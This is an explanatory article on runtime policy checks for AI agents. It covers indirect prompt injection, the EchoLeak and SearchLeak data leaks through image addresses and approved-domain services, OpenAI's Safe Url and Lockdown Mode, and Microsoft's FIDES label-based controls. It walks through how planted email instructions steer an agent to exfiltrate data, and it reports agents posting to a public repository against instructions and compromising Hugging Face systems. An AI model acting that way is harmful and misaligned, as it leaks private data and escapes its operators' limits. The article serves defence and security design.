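# Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents: controlling uploads, messages, sharing changes, credentials and data moved between websites

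## Agent actions, prompt injection and the point where a rule is checked

Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents means checking each of an agent's actions, with software outside the model, before the action takes effect. An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing actions that ordinary software carries out. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, document stores, chat systems and browsers so that employees can delegate chores such as answering routine mail. The same connections can carry company data to people who have no right to see it, either because an outsider planted text where the agent would read it or because the model made a mistake. Checking the action covers both cases because the check does not depend on why the model chose the action.

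### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and presents the same pattern as the core of every agent:

1. The user makes a request. The agent's software puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the tools available.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response as a series of tokens (short pieces of text, each represented by a number).
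3. The response is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as `send_message`, with its arguments filled in: the recipient, the text.
4. The software runs the function.
5. The software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

The model only produces text, so nothing leaves the company until the software runs a function. Just before running it, the software has the complete tool call in machine-readable form, so this is the natural point to apply a rule.

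The prompt also grows. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and each turn's history goes into the next turn's prompt, so an email that the agent read at nine o'clock can still influence an action at eleven. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item the application cannot read. Finding out later which email influenced which action therefore requires a separate record.

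### How an email can influence a later tool call

Suppose an employee at a wholesaler asks an agent to go through her unread mail and write the weekly sales summary for her manager. The agent calls a function that reads the inbox. One message, from an outsider, asks an ordinary question about a delivery but also contains instructions for any agent that reads it. The software appends the whole message to the prompt. The agent then opens the confidential price file, which it needs for the summary. When the software next queries the model, the prompt contains the employee's request, the outsider's instructions and the prices. The model may respond with a `send_message` call that has the outsider as recipient and the prices as text. The employee's account permits every step, so the prices can leak without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server.

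This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. A language model can't separate them this way because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including both instructions and data.

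Codex gives each item in a prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant). According to Bolin, the role indicates how much weight the content should have, and weight is a matter of degree. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

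Training a model to respect the markings helps more. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of prompt injection in job application screening, calls such training the strongest available evidence that separation works. But a team that rents a hosted model cannot retrain it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, also reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past models trained this way, and conjectures that they always will.

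*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share one internal representation and the architecture doesn't enforce a separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention, and only for that class of architecture. A model of that class could still resist most attacks, and a different design might escape the result. But resisting most attacks isn't enough for a company that needs a guarantee about its price file.

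Completely separating instructions from data might not be desirable. An employee who asks an agent to work through an attached checklist wants it to follow the instructions in that document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about technical documentation and web links, which an agent has to act on to be of much use. Somebody or something therefore has to decide which instructions in the data the agent should follow, and for which purposes. David C advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes get this wrong, to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit those tools with safeguards that contain no language model.

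### Five outbound actions and three conditions for a leak

An outbound action is any action that can carry data to new readers. The table sets out five kinds and what each gives away.

| Action | Who gains access | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Everyone who can open the destination folder or site, and the company that runs it | The whole file, including parts the user may have forgotten, such as hidden sheets or comments |
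| Message | Every recipient or channel member | The text and its attachments |
| Sharing change | The people added, or anyone who holds the link | The document where it already lies, usually with later edits |
| Credential entry | The site that receives the password, and the agent, which can then act in the account | The password, and whatever the account can reach |
| Movement of data between sites | The operator of the second site, and anyone to whom that site shows the data | Whatever the agent copied from the first site |

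A sharing change is easy to overlook because no data moves. The file stays in its folder, but more people can read it. Entering credentials lets somebody else use the account, so the damage depends on what they do with it afterwards.

None of these actions is inherently a leak. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could have created), and it can communicate with the outside. The wholesaler's agent met all three conditions with just a mailbox and a price file. A mailbox alone comes close to meeting them, since it holds private correspondence, accepts text from strangers and can send mail.

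Willison counts any web request as a way for data to leave, even one that only loads an image. He also counts a link that the agent shows to the user, since clicking it can send the data out. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web application security, and advises users to avoid the combination entirely. That works for an agent that summarises public web pages, which does not need private data. But an office assistant is much less useful if it may not read incoming mail or may not answer it, so companies that want one have to allow the combination in general and block the particular action that would complete a leak.

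Agents also overstep their instructions without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack but posted them to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people still saw and used the results.

### The policy engine and its answers

A policy engine is software outside the model that decides, before a tool call runs, whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering post on prototypes for GitHub Copilot and other agents, explains the reasoning with the rule of thumb that a model error or an injected instruction can make an agent do anything it can do at a user's request. The policy engine therefore relies on the tool call, the written rules and facts that an attacker cannot alter, and ignores the model's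 own judgement. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime in which the model proposes an action and the host application authorises it.

If the answer is "allow", the function runs. If it is "deny", the software returns a refusal instead of a result, and the model can try something else or tell the user. If it is "ask", the software suspends the call. In AEGIS, an open-source checking layer (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), the agent runs no tools and sends no queries to the model while it waits. A reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the reasons for concern, and has five minutes to choose. The drawback of "ask" is that people who face many approval requests stop reading them closely.

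The most important question is whether a rule is checked before or after the agent acts. Many companies already log what their agents do, but Yuan and colleagues point out that a log written after execution cannot recall a message. Checking beforehand adds little delay. On a local installation, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a typical model response takes one to thirty seconds. AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. These results deserve less weight because the developers assembled the attacks themselves from known techniques, and AEGIS searches the arguments for 22 kinds of suspicious text. Such a search would probably miss a short, polite message that quotes next quarter's prices to the wrong customer. Catching that message requires information about where the prices came from and who may read them, which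 the call's arguments do not contain.

A policy engine enforces a rule as written, even if the rule doesn't match what was meant, and making the engine faster or extending its coverage doesn't fix this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem how to verify that a formal rule matches what the user and the company meant by phrases such as "do not share sensitive data".

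### Where the check can sit

The agent framework, the software that runs the loop, has the most information about the task. It holds the user's request, the earlier tool results and the full arguments of the next call, so it can relate an outgoing message to an earlier email. The security module in Microsoft's Agent Framework runs at this point, once after each tool call to record what kind of data came back and once before the next call to apply the rules. However, the framework can check only what passes through it. Yuan and colleagues exclude from their protection any call that a program makes outside the client they have instrumented. If an agent may run scripts, the framework receives the command that starts a script but can easily miss the connection that the script opens.

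A tool gateway is a server between agents and their tools. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. A gateway can inspect the name, arguments and result of every call that passes through it, from any agent, and a whole company can use one set of rules. It can also query the service behind the tool, for example to check who belongs to a chat channel. It has no information about the conversation that led to a call unless the agent's software provides it. Microsoft's prototypes therefore attach labels to each call that record whether an outsider could have influenced it and who may read its contents.

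Agents that operate websites need a check in the browser. Their tool call may be only a left click at a pair of screen coordinates, which gives a framework or gateway almost no information about the action. The browser has access to which site is open, what is under the pointer and which cookies go to which site. In a sample program in OpenAI's developer guide to computer use, the application compares the coordinates of a proposed click with the current position of the one control the agent may press, and refuses everything else.

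The operating system works with processes, files and network connections. Its restrictions can apply to every program on the machine, including scripts the agent has just written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of stopping a browser from writing to a certain directory. Data loss prevention products, which inspect data leaving a company, can also work at this level. But the operating system can't determine what a write or a connection means in the application, since an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger may use the same connection to the same server.

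A check at any of these positions may cover less than it seems to. The sandbox in Codex, a set of limits on files and network access, applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user adds through MCP run outside it and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own limits. A larger failure of the same kind occurred when OpenAI agents in internal evaluations compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the operators had restricted direct connections to the internet, but a shared service for fetching software packages could still make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The paper recommends complete mediation, an old principle of computer security that requires every route to a protected resource to pass a check. Several checks at different positions can meet this requirement if together they cover every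 route.

### Fixed permissions and dynamic policies

A fixed permission gives the same answer to every request of the same kind. Phone apps largely rely on such permissions. An Android developer knows what the app does and can declare in advance which permissions it needs, such as access to the camera or the address book. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this approach does not suit agents, because the user sets a new task with every request and the task may change along the way. It gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains. One network command was always exempt from approval, whatever the agent had read beforehand, even though the command could be used to send out secret keys inside the server name it looked up.

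A dynamic policy is a rule whose result depends on the state when the agent makes the call. That state may include what the agent has read, who can currently open the destination or which page the browser shows. Jin and colleagues say that the user's consent, the tool's source and the condition of the session should count, among other things. David C relays a simple version from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's.

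If the wholesaler's agent has a fixed permission to send mail, it can send the price list to the outsider. A fixed ban on external mail prevents this but also blocks the answer about the delivery. A dynamic policy can let the agent answer the delivery question as long as it has not opened the price file, and require a person's approval for external mail once it has.

A dynamic rule can still give the same answer whenever it is given the same facts. For example, it can compare a list of channel members with a list of permitted readers. Some designs instead have a second language model decide case by case, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that such a judge has no precise specification to satisfy and is open to the same manipulation as the agent. A rule that compares lists needs those lists to be correct and current. OpenAI's sample program runs its position test twice, once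 to approve the click and again immediately before it clicks, because the page may have changed in between. The list of people who can read a channel or a shared folder can change just as quickly, and an approval based on the old list then covers people nobody considered.

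## EchoLeak: company data leaving in a web address

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. It let an outsider obtain internal data by sending a single email. The data left the company in the address of an image in Copilot's answer. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Copilot did not have to call a tool for uploading files or sending messages.

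Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the rest of the timeline from public material. Microsoft did some repair work in the spring, completed the fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the details. Customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, since the only visible sign was something like a broken image.

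*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists it as 7.5, based on a calculation that includes a loss of confidentiality but no damage to data or service.

### From an outside email to an outside server

Copilot works by retrieval. When an employee asks a question, software searches the data she has access to and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. The leak took five steps:

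1. An outsider sends the employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant. The email sits in her mailbox.
2. Later she asks Copilot about her work. The retrieval software adds internal passages to the prompt, and the outsider's email with them.
3. The model follows the planted instructions. Its answer includes an image address, and part of that address is internal data from the prompt.
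4. The program that displays the answer, such as Outlook or Teams, automatically requests the image.
5. The request goes to a Microsoft service, which fetches the outsider's address on the program's behalf. The outsider's server logs the address, including the data.

The fourth step works because a web address can contain data as well as the name of a server. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, the site receives the complete address the browser requests, and many sites log it. If the wholesaler's agent requested an image whose address ended in next quarter's price, the site's operator would learn the price even if no such image existed.

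The program that displayed Copilot's answers gave it a way to communicate with the outside, the third of Willison's conditions for a leak. A company might have missed this because, as Reddy and Gujral note, Copilot could not send email on its own. A policy engine that checks only tool calls would not have checked Copilot's answer, which was a message. To cover this route, the software has to treat displaying a link or image as an outbound action and apply a rule to each address before displaying it.

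Checking an agent's answer for signs of a leak is not enough, because any model can send data in a background request that leaves no trace in the answer. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran 480 tests in which an agent retrieved web pages, some of them malicious. The agent sent out private data from its session with a probability of about 0.89, even when the answer shown to the user looked harmless. They used a small model with seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might follow planted instructions less often.

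### The controls in place and the approved domain

Microsoft had three controls on this path, in addition to whatever spam filters the customer used.

| Control | Where it acted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | On incoming text, before the model used it | Detect and block planted instructions |
| Link redaction | On the model's answer, before display | Remove links to outside sites |
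| Content security policy | In the browser | Block images from any domain not on an approved list |

The attack succeeded against all three. The failure of the third is the most useful for designing a rule, because the browser followed its list and connected only to an approved Microsoft domain. The service at that domain then made its own request from Microsoft's servers, where the browser's list had no effect. Approving a domain therefore means approving everything its services will do for a caller, and some services fetch any address they receive. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face reached the internet through a similar service.

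### SearchLeak, one year later

Writing for Aim Labs, Ravia (2025) warned in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that other retrieval-based assistants might have the same weakness. The weakness later reappeared in Copilot itself. *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the data security company Varonis, describes a leak through Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, rates the flaw critical with a score of 6.5, records no exploitation and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it.

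Unlike in EchoLeak, the instructions arrived in a link to Microsoft's own site, which the employee had to click once. Copilot then searched her data with her permissions. The data left in nearly the same way as in EchoLeak. An image address containing internal data pointed to an approved Microsoft domain, and a service there fetched the outsider's address from its own servers. Microsoft had evidently not removed every forwarding service from its approved lists after fixing EchoLeak.

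In SearchLeak, a control also acted too late. Copilot's software made images in an answer harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived, so it had already sent the image request by then. Varonis recommends cleaning output as it is displayed and checking approved domains for services that fetch addresses supplied by users.

The demonstration extracted only an email's subject line. Subject lines often contain login codes, so a few characters can be enough to take over an account. A control that only reduces how much data can leave may still let the most valuable item through.

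### Requesting nothing automatically

The simplest rule for links and images is that the display program requests nothing until a person clicks. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak at its fourth step. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft introduced a similar restriction in May 2023, when it generally prevented its Bing Chat assistant from loading images after the blog's author reported the same kind of leak. Microsoft had therefore known about this kind of leak for about two years when EchoLeak became public.

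The rule needs almost no information because the program doesn't have to judge any address. But the rule leaves the link in place, and anyone who clicks it sends the data. They are unlikely to notice the data if it is buried in a long address that appears to belong to a useful source.

Other programs may also make the request. Many messaging apps fetch a linked page to show a preview, and the security company PromptArmor warns that an agent's message can leak data this way without anyone clicking the link. Willison (2024) reports a fix from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is that an application that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. A developer who connects an agent to several apps has to find the equivalent setting in each, if there is one. An agent whose job is to read the web can't work under this rule, because a person would have to approve every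 page.

### Exact addresses instead of approved domains

A stricter list contains complete addresses, and the policy engine refuses any address that doesn't match one of them exactly, so the model can't send data out by adding it to an address. This suits an agent that always consults the same few pages.

Listing every permitted address becomes awkward when part of the address has to change. Suppose the wholesaler's agent looks up parcels on a carrier's site, where each address ends in a tracking number. The company can't list those numbers in advance. If it permits any ending, the model can put a price where the tracking number belongs, and the carrier's server receives it. A better rule would take the number from the company's shipping records and let the model choose only which parcel to look up.

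Redirects are also a problem, because a page at an approved address may send the browser to another site. OpenAI gives this as one reason it does not rely on lists of trusted sites. Reddy and Gujral recommend following redirects and checking where they end before displaying a link. This check would still miss a request that an approved service makes from its own servers, as in EchoLeak, so a company has to know what a service does before adding it to the list.

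Reddy and Gujral include a table estimating, without experiments, which defences would stop an attack like EchoLeak. They expect address lists and strict browser policies to stop the automatic leak, and expect marking outside text in the prompt or monitoring outgoing data to fail. The prediction for address lists holds only if no listed service forwards requests. They also write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, although their table rates using only internal sources by default as insufficient. That restriction might well have worked, but Copilot could not then have answered a question that needs both a customer's email and an internal file.

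### Checking that an address was already public

OpenAI's link check tests whether an address existed before the agent produced it. A crawler, a program that collects pages from the public web as a search engine does, builds an index of addresses without access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index. The agent can load the address if it is there. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

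The reasoning is that an address someone published independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Unlike a list of trusted sites, the check doesn't depend on the domain's reputation. The address in EchoLeak belonged to a trusted Microsoft domain but contained freshly inserted data, so such a check would probably have rejected it. The check would have had to run in the program that displayed the answer, because Copilot's model never fetched the image itself.

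OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url. Safe Url also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations. The warning shows the user the information that would be sent, which helps her decide better than the address alone would.

Google has adopted a similar rule for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that a deterministic check, one that gives the same answer for the same input, restricts addresses generated by the model to known, public ones to keep them from carrying private information out. Neither Parker nor OpenAI's post gives figures for how often such checks stop leaks or obstruct legitimate tasks.

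Many addresses that employees need are not in any public index, such as an invoice link that a supplier sends to one customer, or most of a company's internal network. The agent has to ask about these or give up, unless the company adds its own exact list. Frequent questions lead to careless approvals, a danger OpenAI also sees in strict site lists.

Embrace The Red points out that an agent can still leak a little information through its choice among known public addresses, and suggests restricting repeated visits to the same address within a session. Even a small leak may be enough to reveal a short login code. The post adds that a company's own developers may not apply the check in every app, and notes that OpenAI's earlier version of the check was missing from its macOS and iOS apps.

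The check also covers only data in the address. If the agent opens a public page and types the price list into a form there, the prices leave even though the address is public. OpenAI limits its claim to quiet leaks through the address and does not promise that the page's content is trustworthy.

### Lockdown Mode

For users with especially sensitive data, OpenAI offers a setting that removes most of these requests instead of judging each one. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and an update in June extended it to personal accounts. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. ChatGPT cannot show images in its ordinary answers, and Deep Research and agent mode are off. Willison approves of the fixed rules because they don't rely on an AI judge, but he infers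 from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that the setting cannot guarantee that no data leaves. Instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and the setting does not change Codex's network access. In workspaces that a company manages, connected apps stay available if an administrator has enabled them, and an app that can write data may provide a new way out. The page advises administrators against enabling a write action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see its effects. For a message or a shared file, this means finding out who can read the destination, which no check on web addresses can determine.

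## FIDES: deciding from data labels whether a tool call may run

A message may go to a channel only if everyone in the channel is allowed to read the message. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, makes it possible to check this by labeling data as tools read it and carrying those labels over to whatever the model writes next.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) as a planner, the part of an agent's software that decides what goes into each prompt and what to do with the model's reply. FIDES uses information-flow control, a method that dates from the 1970s. Microsoft announced a version for developers in May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*.

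FIDES assumes that the user, the standing instructions, the models and the tools can be trusted, so malicious tools are outside its scope. It also assumes that an attacker can alter some of the data the tools fetch, such as emails and web pages, and can see the effects of some tool calls.

### Labels and how they combine

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. Each label has a simple version with two levels and a more detailed version that lists people. When the agent derives new data from two sources, FIDES computes the new label with the join operation (⊔).

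| Label | Possible values | Join of two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, as a level | T (trusted) or U (untrusted) | U if either is U |
| Integrity, as a list | The people who could have written the data | Everyone on either list (union) |
| Confidentiality, as a level | L (public) or H (secret) | H if either is H |
| Confidentiality, as a list | The people who may read the data | Only those on both lists (intersection) |

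Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another. Only Ben and Carla may then read a text that draws on both. If the lists instead show who could have written each document, any of the four could have contributed to the text.

The labels form a lattice with an order, written ⊑, that runs from less to more restrictive, so T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. For reader sets, a shorter list is more restrictive. Any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label at least as restrictive as both. Combining data can therefore never make it more trusted or open it to more readers.

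In the wholesaler example, the outsider's email has the label (U, {outsider, employee}), because an outsider wrote it and those two people received it. The price file might have the label (T, {employee, manager}). Anything the model writes with both in its prompt gets the join of their labels, (U, {employee}).

### Tracking labels through the agent loop

Costa and colleagues add labels and a policy check to the ordinary agent loop in what they call Algorithm 4. In each round, the planner receives the latest message with its label and chooses one of three actions:

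1. **Query the model.** The software gives the reply the join of the labels of everything in the prompt, including the tool descriptions.
2. **Call a tool.** The software checks the call against the policy and runs the tool only if the call passes. The result gets the join of the call's label, the labels of the arguments and the labels of any stored data the tool read. Whatever the tool wrote gets the same label.
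3. **Finish.** The software returns the answer to the user with its label.

Let ℓ_f be the label of the decision to call tool f, let ℓ_1 to ℓ_n be the labels of its arguments, and let τ(x) be the label of a stored item x. If the tool reads items x_1 to x_m, the label of its result is

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_1 ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_n ⊔ τ(x_1) ⊔ … ⊔ τ(x_m)

FIDES cautiously labels each model reply as if every part of the prompt had influenced it, because software cannot reliably tell which parts did. If a tool call fails the check, Algorithm 4 stops altogether. In the version Costa and colleagues tested, the model instead received a refusal and could try another way.

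The first labels come from small programs wrapped around the tools. A wrapper for a mail tool can determine an email's permitted readers from the sender and recipient addresses. It can also label each field separately, marking a timestamp set by the mail server as trusted and the email's body as untrusted.

### The two policies

The first policy covers consequential actions, such as transferring money or deleting a file. A call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted:

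ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_1 ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_n = (T, any readers)

The second policy covers calls that send data somewhere. Let S be the set of people who may read the data and R the set of people who can read the channel. The call may run only if

R ⊆ S

In other words, everyone who can read the channel must be permitted to read the data. R could be the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat.

If a company enforces only the first policy, the agent can send the price file to anyone as long as it has read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues justify this by assuming that such a release is intentional, since no attacker could have influenced the decision. Researchers call this robust declassification. But the first policy would not catch the model's own mistakes, such as picking the wrong customer from the address book.

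If a company enforces only the second policy, planted instructions can still control the agent. They cannot make it send the prices to the outsider, but they can make it send the manager false figures, since he is allowed to read them, or delete a file, since that gives nobody new access to data.

Enforcing both policies closes these gaps, but it also prevents an employee from deliberately sending a document to someone new unless she first changes the document's label or gets an exception.

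### How one email restricts the whole conversation

A basic planner puts every tool result into the conversation history, and the history's label is the join of all the labels in it. After the agent reads one untrusted email, the history is untrusted, so the model's next reply and any tool call in it are untrusted too. The first policy then blocks every consequential action for the rest of the conversation.

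The employee at the wholesaler asked for a sales summary for her manager. Once the agent has read the price file and the outsider's email about the delivery, both policies forbid sending him the summary. The context is untrusted, which violates the first policy. Sending the summary also violates the second, because the manager did not receive the email and the employee is therefore the context's only permitted reader. Both policies forbid sending the summary even if the email is harmless and the summary contains nothing from it.

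Reading more data cannot undo the restriction, since each new item can only lower the trust level or shorten the list of readers. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for their own system, which uses similar labels. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the problem label creep and warns that it can make agents unusable without safe rules for relaxing labels.

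One possible solution is to identify the messages that influenced a reply, regenerate the reply from those messages alone and use only their labels. FIDES is compatible with this method but does not use it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These would block less work, but a wrong estimate could allow a leak. FIDES retains the cautious rule and instead tries to keep untrusted data out of the main model's prompt.

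### Hidden variables, a second model and short answers

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. If a field's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the field's content in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use this name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES replaces it with the content just before the tool runs. Fields that would not change the conversation's label stay visible to the model.

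Hiding the content keeps the conversation trusted, so the decision to make a call can be trusted even when one of the call's arguments is not. A policy can then set different requirements for each part of a call, such as requiring a trusted recipient for `send_message` but accepting untrusted text.

Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. For these, FIDES uses a second language model that has no tools and so cannot act on instructions planted in the text, though they can still distort its answer. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The main model sends the second model a question and the names of the variables to read. The software stores the answer in another hidden variable, whose label is the join of the conversation's label and the labels of the variables used.

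Sometimes the main model needs the answer to choose its next step. It can inspect a variable, but this adds the content to the conversation and changes the conversation's label. FIDES can limit the risk by restricting the second model to a yes/no answer or a choice from a short list. Constrained decoding enforces this by letting the model generate only tokens that fit the required format.

FIDES records an answer's format in its label and ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no answer to a choice from a list to free text. A policy may allow a consequential action after the model has seen an untrusted yes/no answer, because a single bit cannot hold instructions. But the answer can still be false. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose system also limits the format of answers, note that a manipulated model can choose a wrong answer from the permitted ones. Information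 also accumulates across answers, so twenty yes/no answers can carry twenty bits.

### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues illustrate these methods with three requests. They apply an informal rule that a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs.

The first request is to read the top three emails and send them to someone as a Slack message. A basic planner breaks the rule because the model reads the emails before it generates the `send_message` call. With hidden variables, the model calls `read_emails(number=3)` and then sends `#read_emails_0` without seeing the contents, so the user's request alone determines the recipient and the choice of tools.

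The second request is to summarise the emails and send the summary. A model has to read the emails to do this, so the second model writes the summary into a variable, which the main model sends. Both requests are data-independent, meaning the same sequence of calls works whatever the emails contain.

The third request is to check the emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. This is data-dependent because the right sequence of calls depends on the emails. FIDES handles it in five steps:

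1. The main model calls `read_emails(number=3)`, and the software stores the emails in a variable.
2. The second model answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The main model inspects the answer.
4. If it is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model calls `set_event` with that variable.

The third step brings one bit of untrusted data into the conversation, which technically breaks the rule. The company has to decide that the agent can safely create a calendar entry after seeing a yes/no answer. The event's details still come from the email, so an outsider who invents a meeting can choose its participants. If the calendar sends them invitations, creating the event also sends data, and the policy should check the recipients.

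### The AgentDojo test

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It contained 97 user tasks, along with 36 injection tasks that each set a goal for the attacker. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment and ran the agents on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

How the two policies applied depended on the tool. For most tools that send messages, a call could run if it satisfied either policy. Tools that transfer money, change passwords or share files could run whenever the decision to call them was trusted, whatever the labels of the arguments. Adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both policies. The reader policy also blocked messages containing untrusted links, because such links could carry data out in a web request.

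Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the model from inspecting hidden text and then acting on it. The best alternative in the comparison, which asks a model at the start which tools the task needs and removes the rest, let 20 injections through. With policy checks, no injections succeeded against either the basic planner or FIDES.

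Costa and colleagues do not give the number of attempts. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a later planner, counts 949 attacked runs and 97 user tasks in version 1.2.2 of the benchmark. If the FIDES test was about the same size, attacks without checks succeeded in roughly 16 per cent of runs with the basic planner and 2 per cent with FIDES.

Costa and colleagues corrected these counts manually. They left out cases where the benchmark counted a blocked call as a success, where the policy permitted the attacker's action, or where the attack changed only the text of an answer. "None" therefore means that no attack broke a written rule. In one permitted case, the agent created a calendar event without participants, which was harmless but still achieved what the injection task called for.

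The test also gave FIDES unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so no attack came from data labelled as trusted. A company does not know in advance where attacks will come from. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but little evidence of how often a company would get them right.

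The tested planner hid data based only on its integrity label, not its confidentiality label, and it did not use constrained decoding. The test therefore provides no evidence on how well restricted answers work.

### The cost in completed tasks

With checks, the basic planner was as safe as FIDES in this test, but hiding data lets the agent complete more of its legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each planner completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

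| Environment | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than the basic planner with checks. This figure is a difference in percentage points. Across the four environments, FIDES completed an average of 50.0 per cent of tasks and the basic planner 41.9 per cent, a relative improvement of about 19 per cent.

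Banking and Slack are worst affected because more than 40 per cent of their tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5 per cent in the workspace. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks these tasks because its first policy forbids following instructions from an untrusted file.

FIDES did worse than the basic planner in the travel environment. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data brought no benefit there. GPT-4o also often confused the variables' names or didn't use the second model when it should have. Even without policy checks, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic planner.

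With the stronger o1, a reasoning model also from 2024, the gap without checks shrank to 6.3 points. With checks, FIDES led the basic planner by about 16 points. Blocked attacks did not disrupt its work much. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed between 38 and 64 per cent of user tasks while under attack, depending on the environment.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the FIDES policies without hidden variables. It applied them to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and left the agent's loop unchanged. The agent completed 32.2 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack, down from 79.0 per cent without the policies. The attack success rate fell from 25.2 to 1.5 per cent, or to 1.0 per cent if blocked calls do not count as successes. These results support the finding of Costa and colleagues that strict label checks stop most attacks but make a basic planner much less useful.

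### Newer models and human approvals

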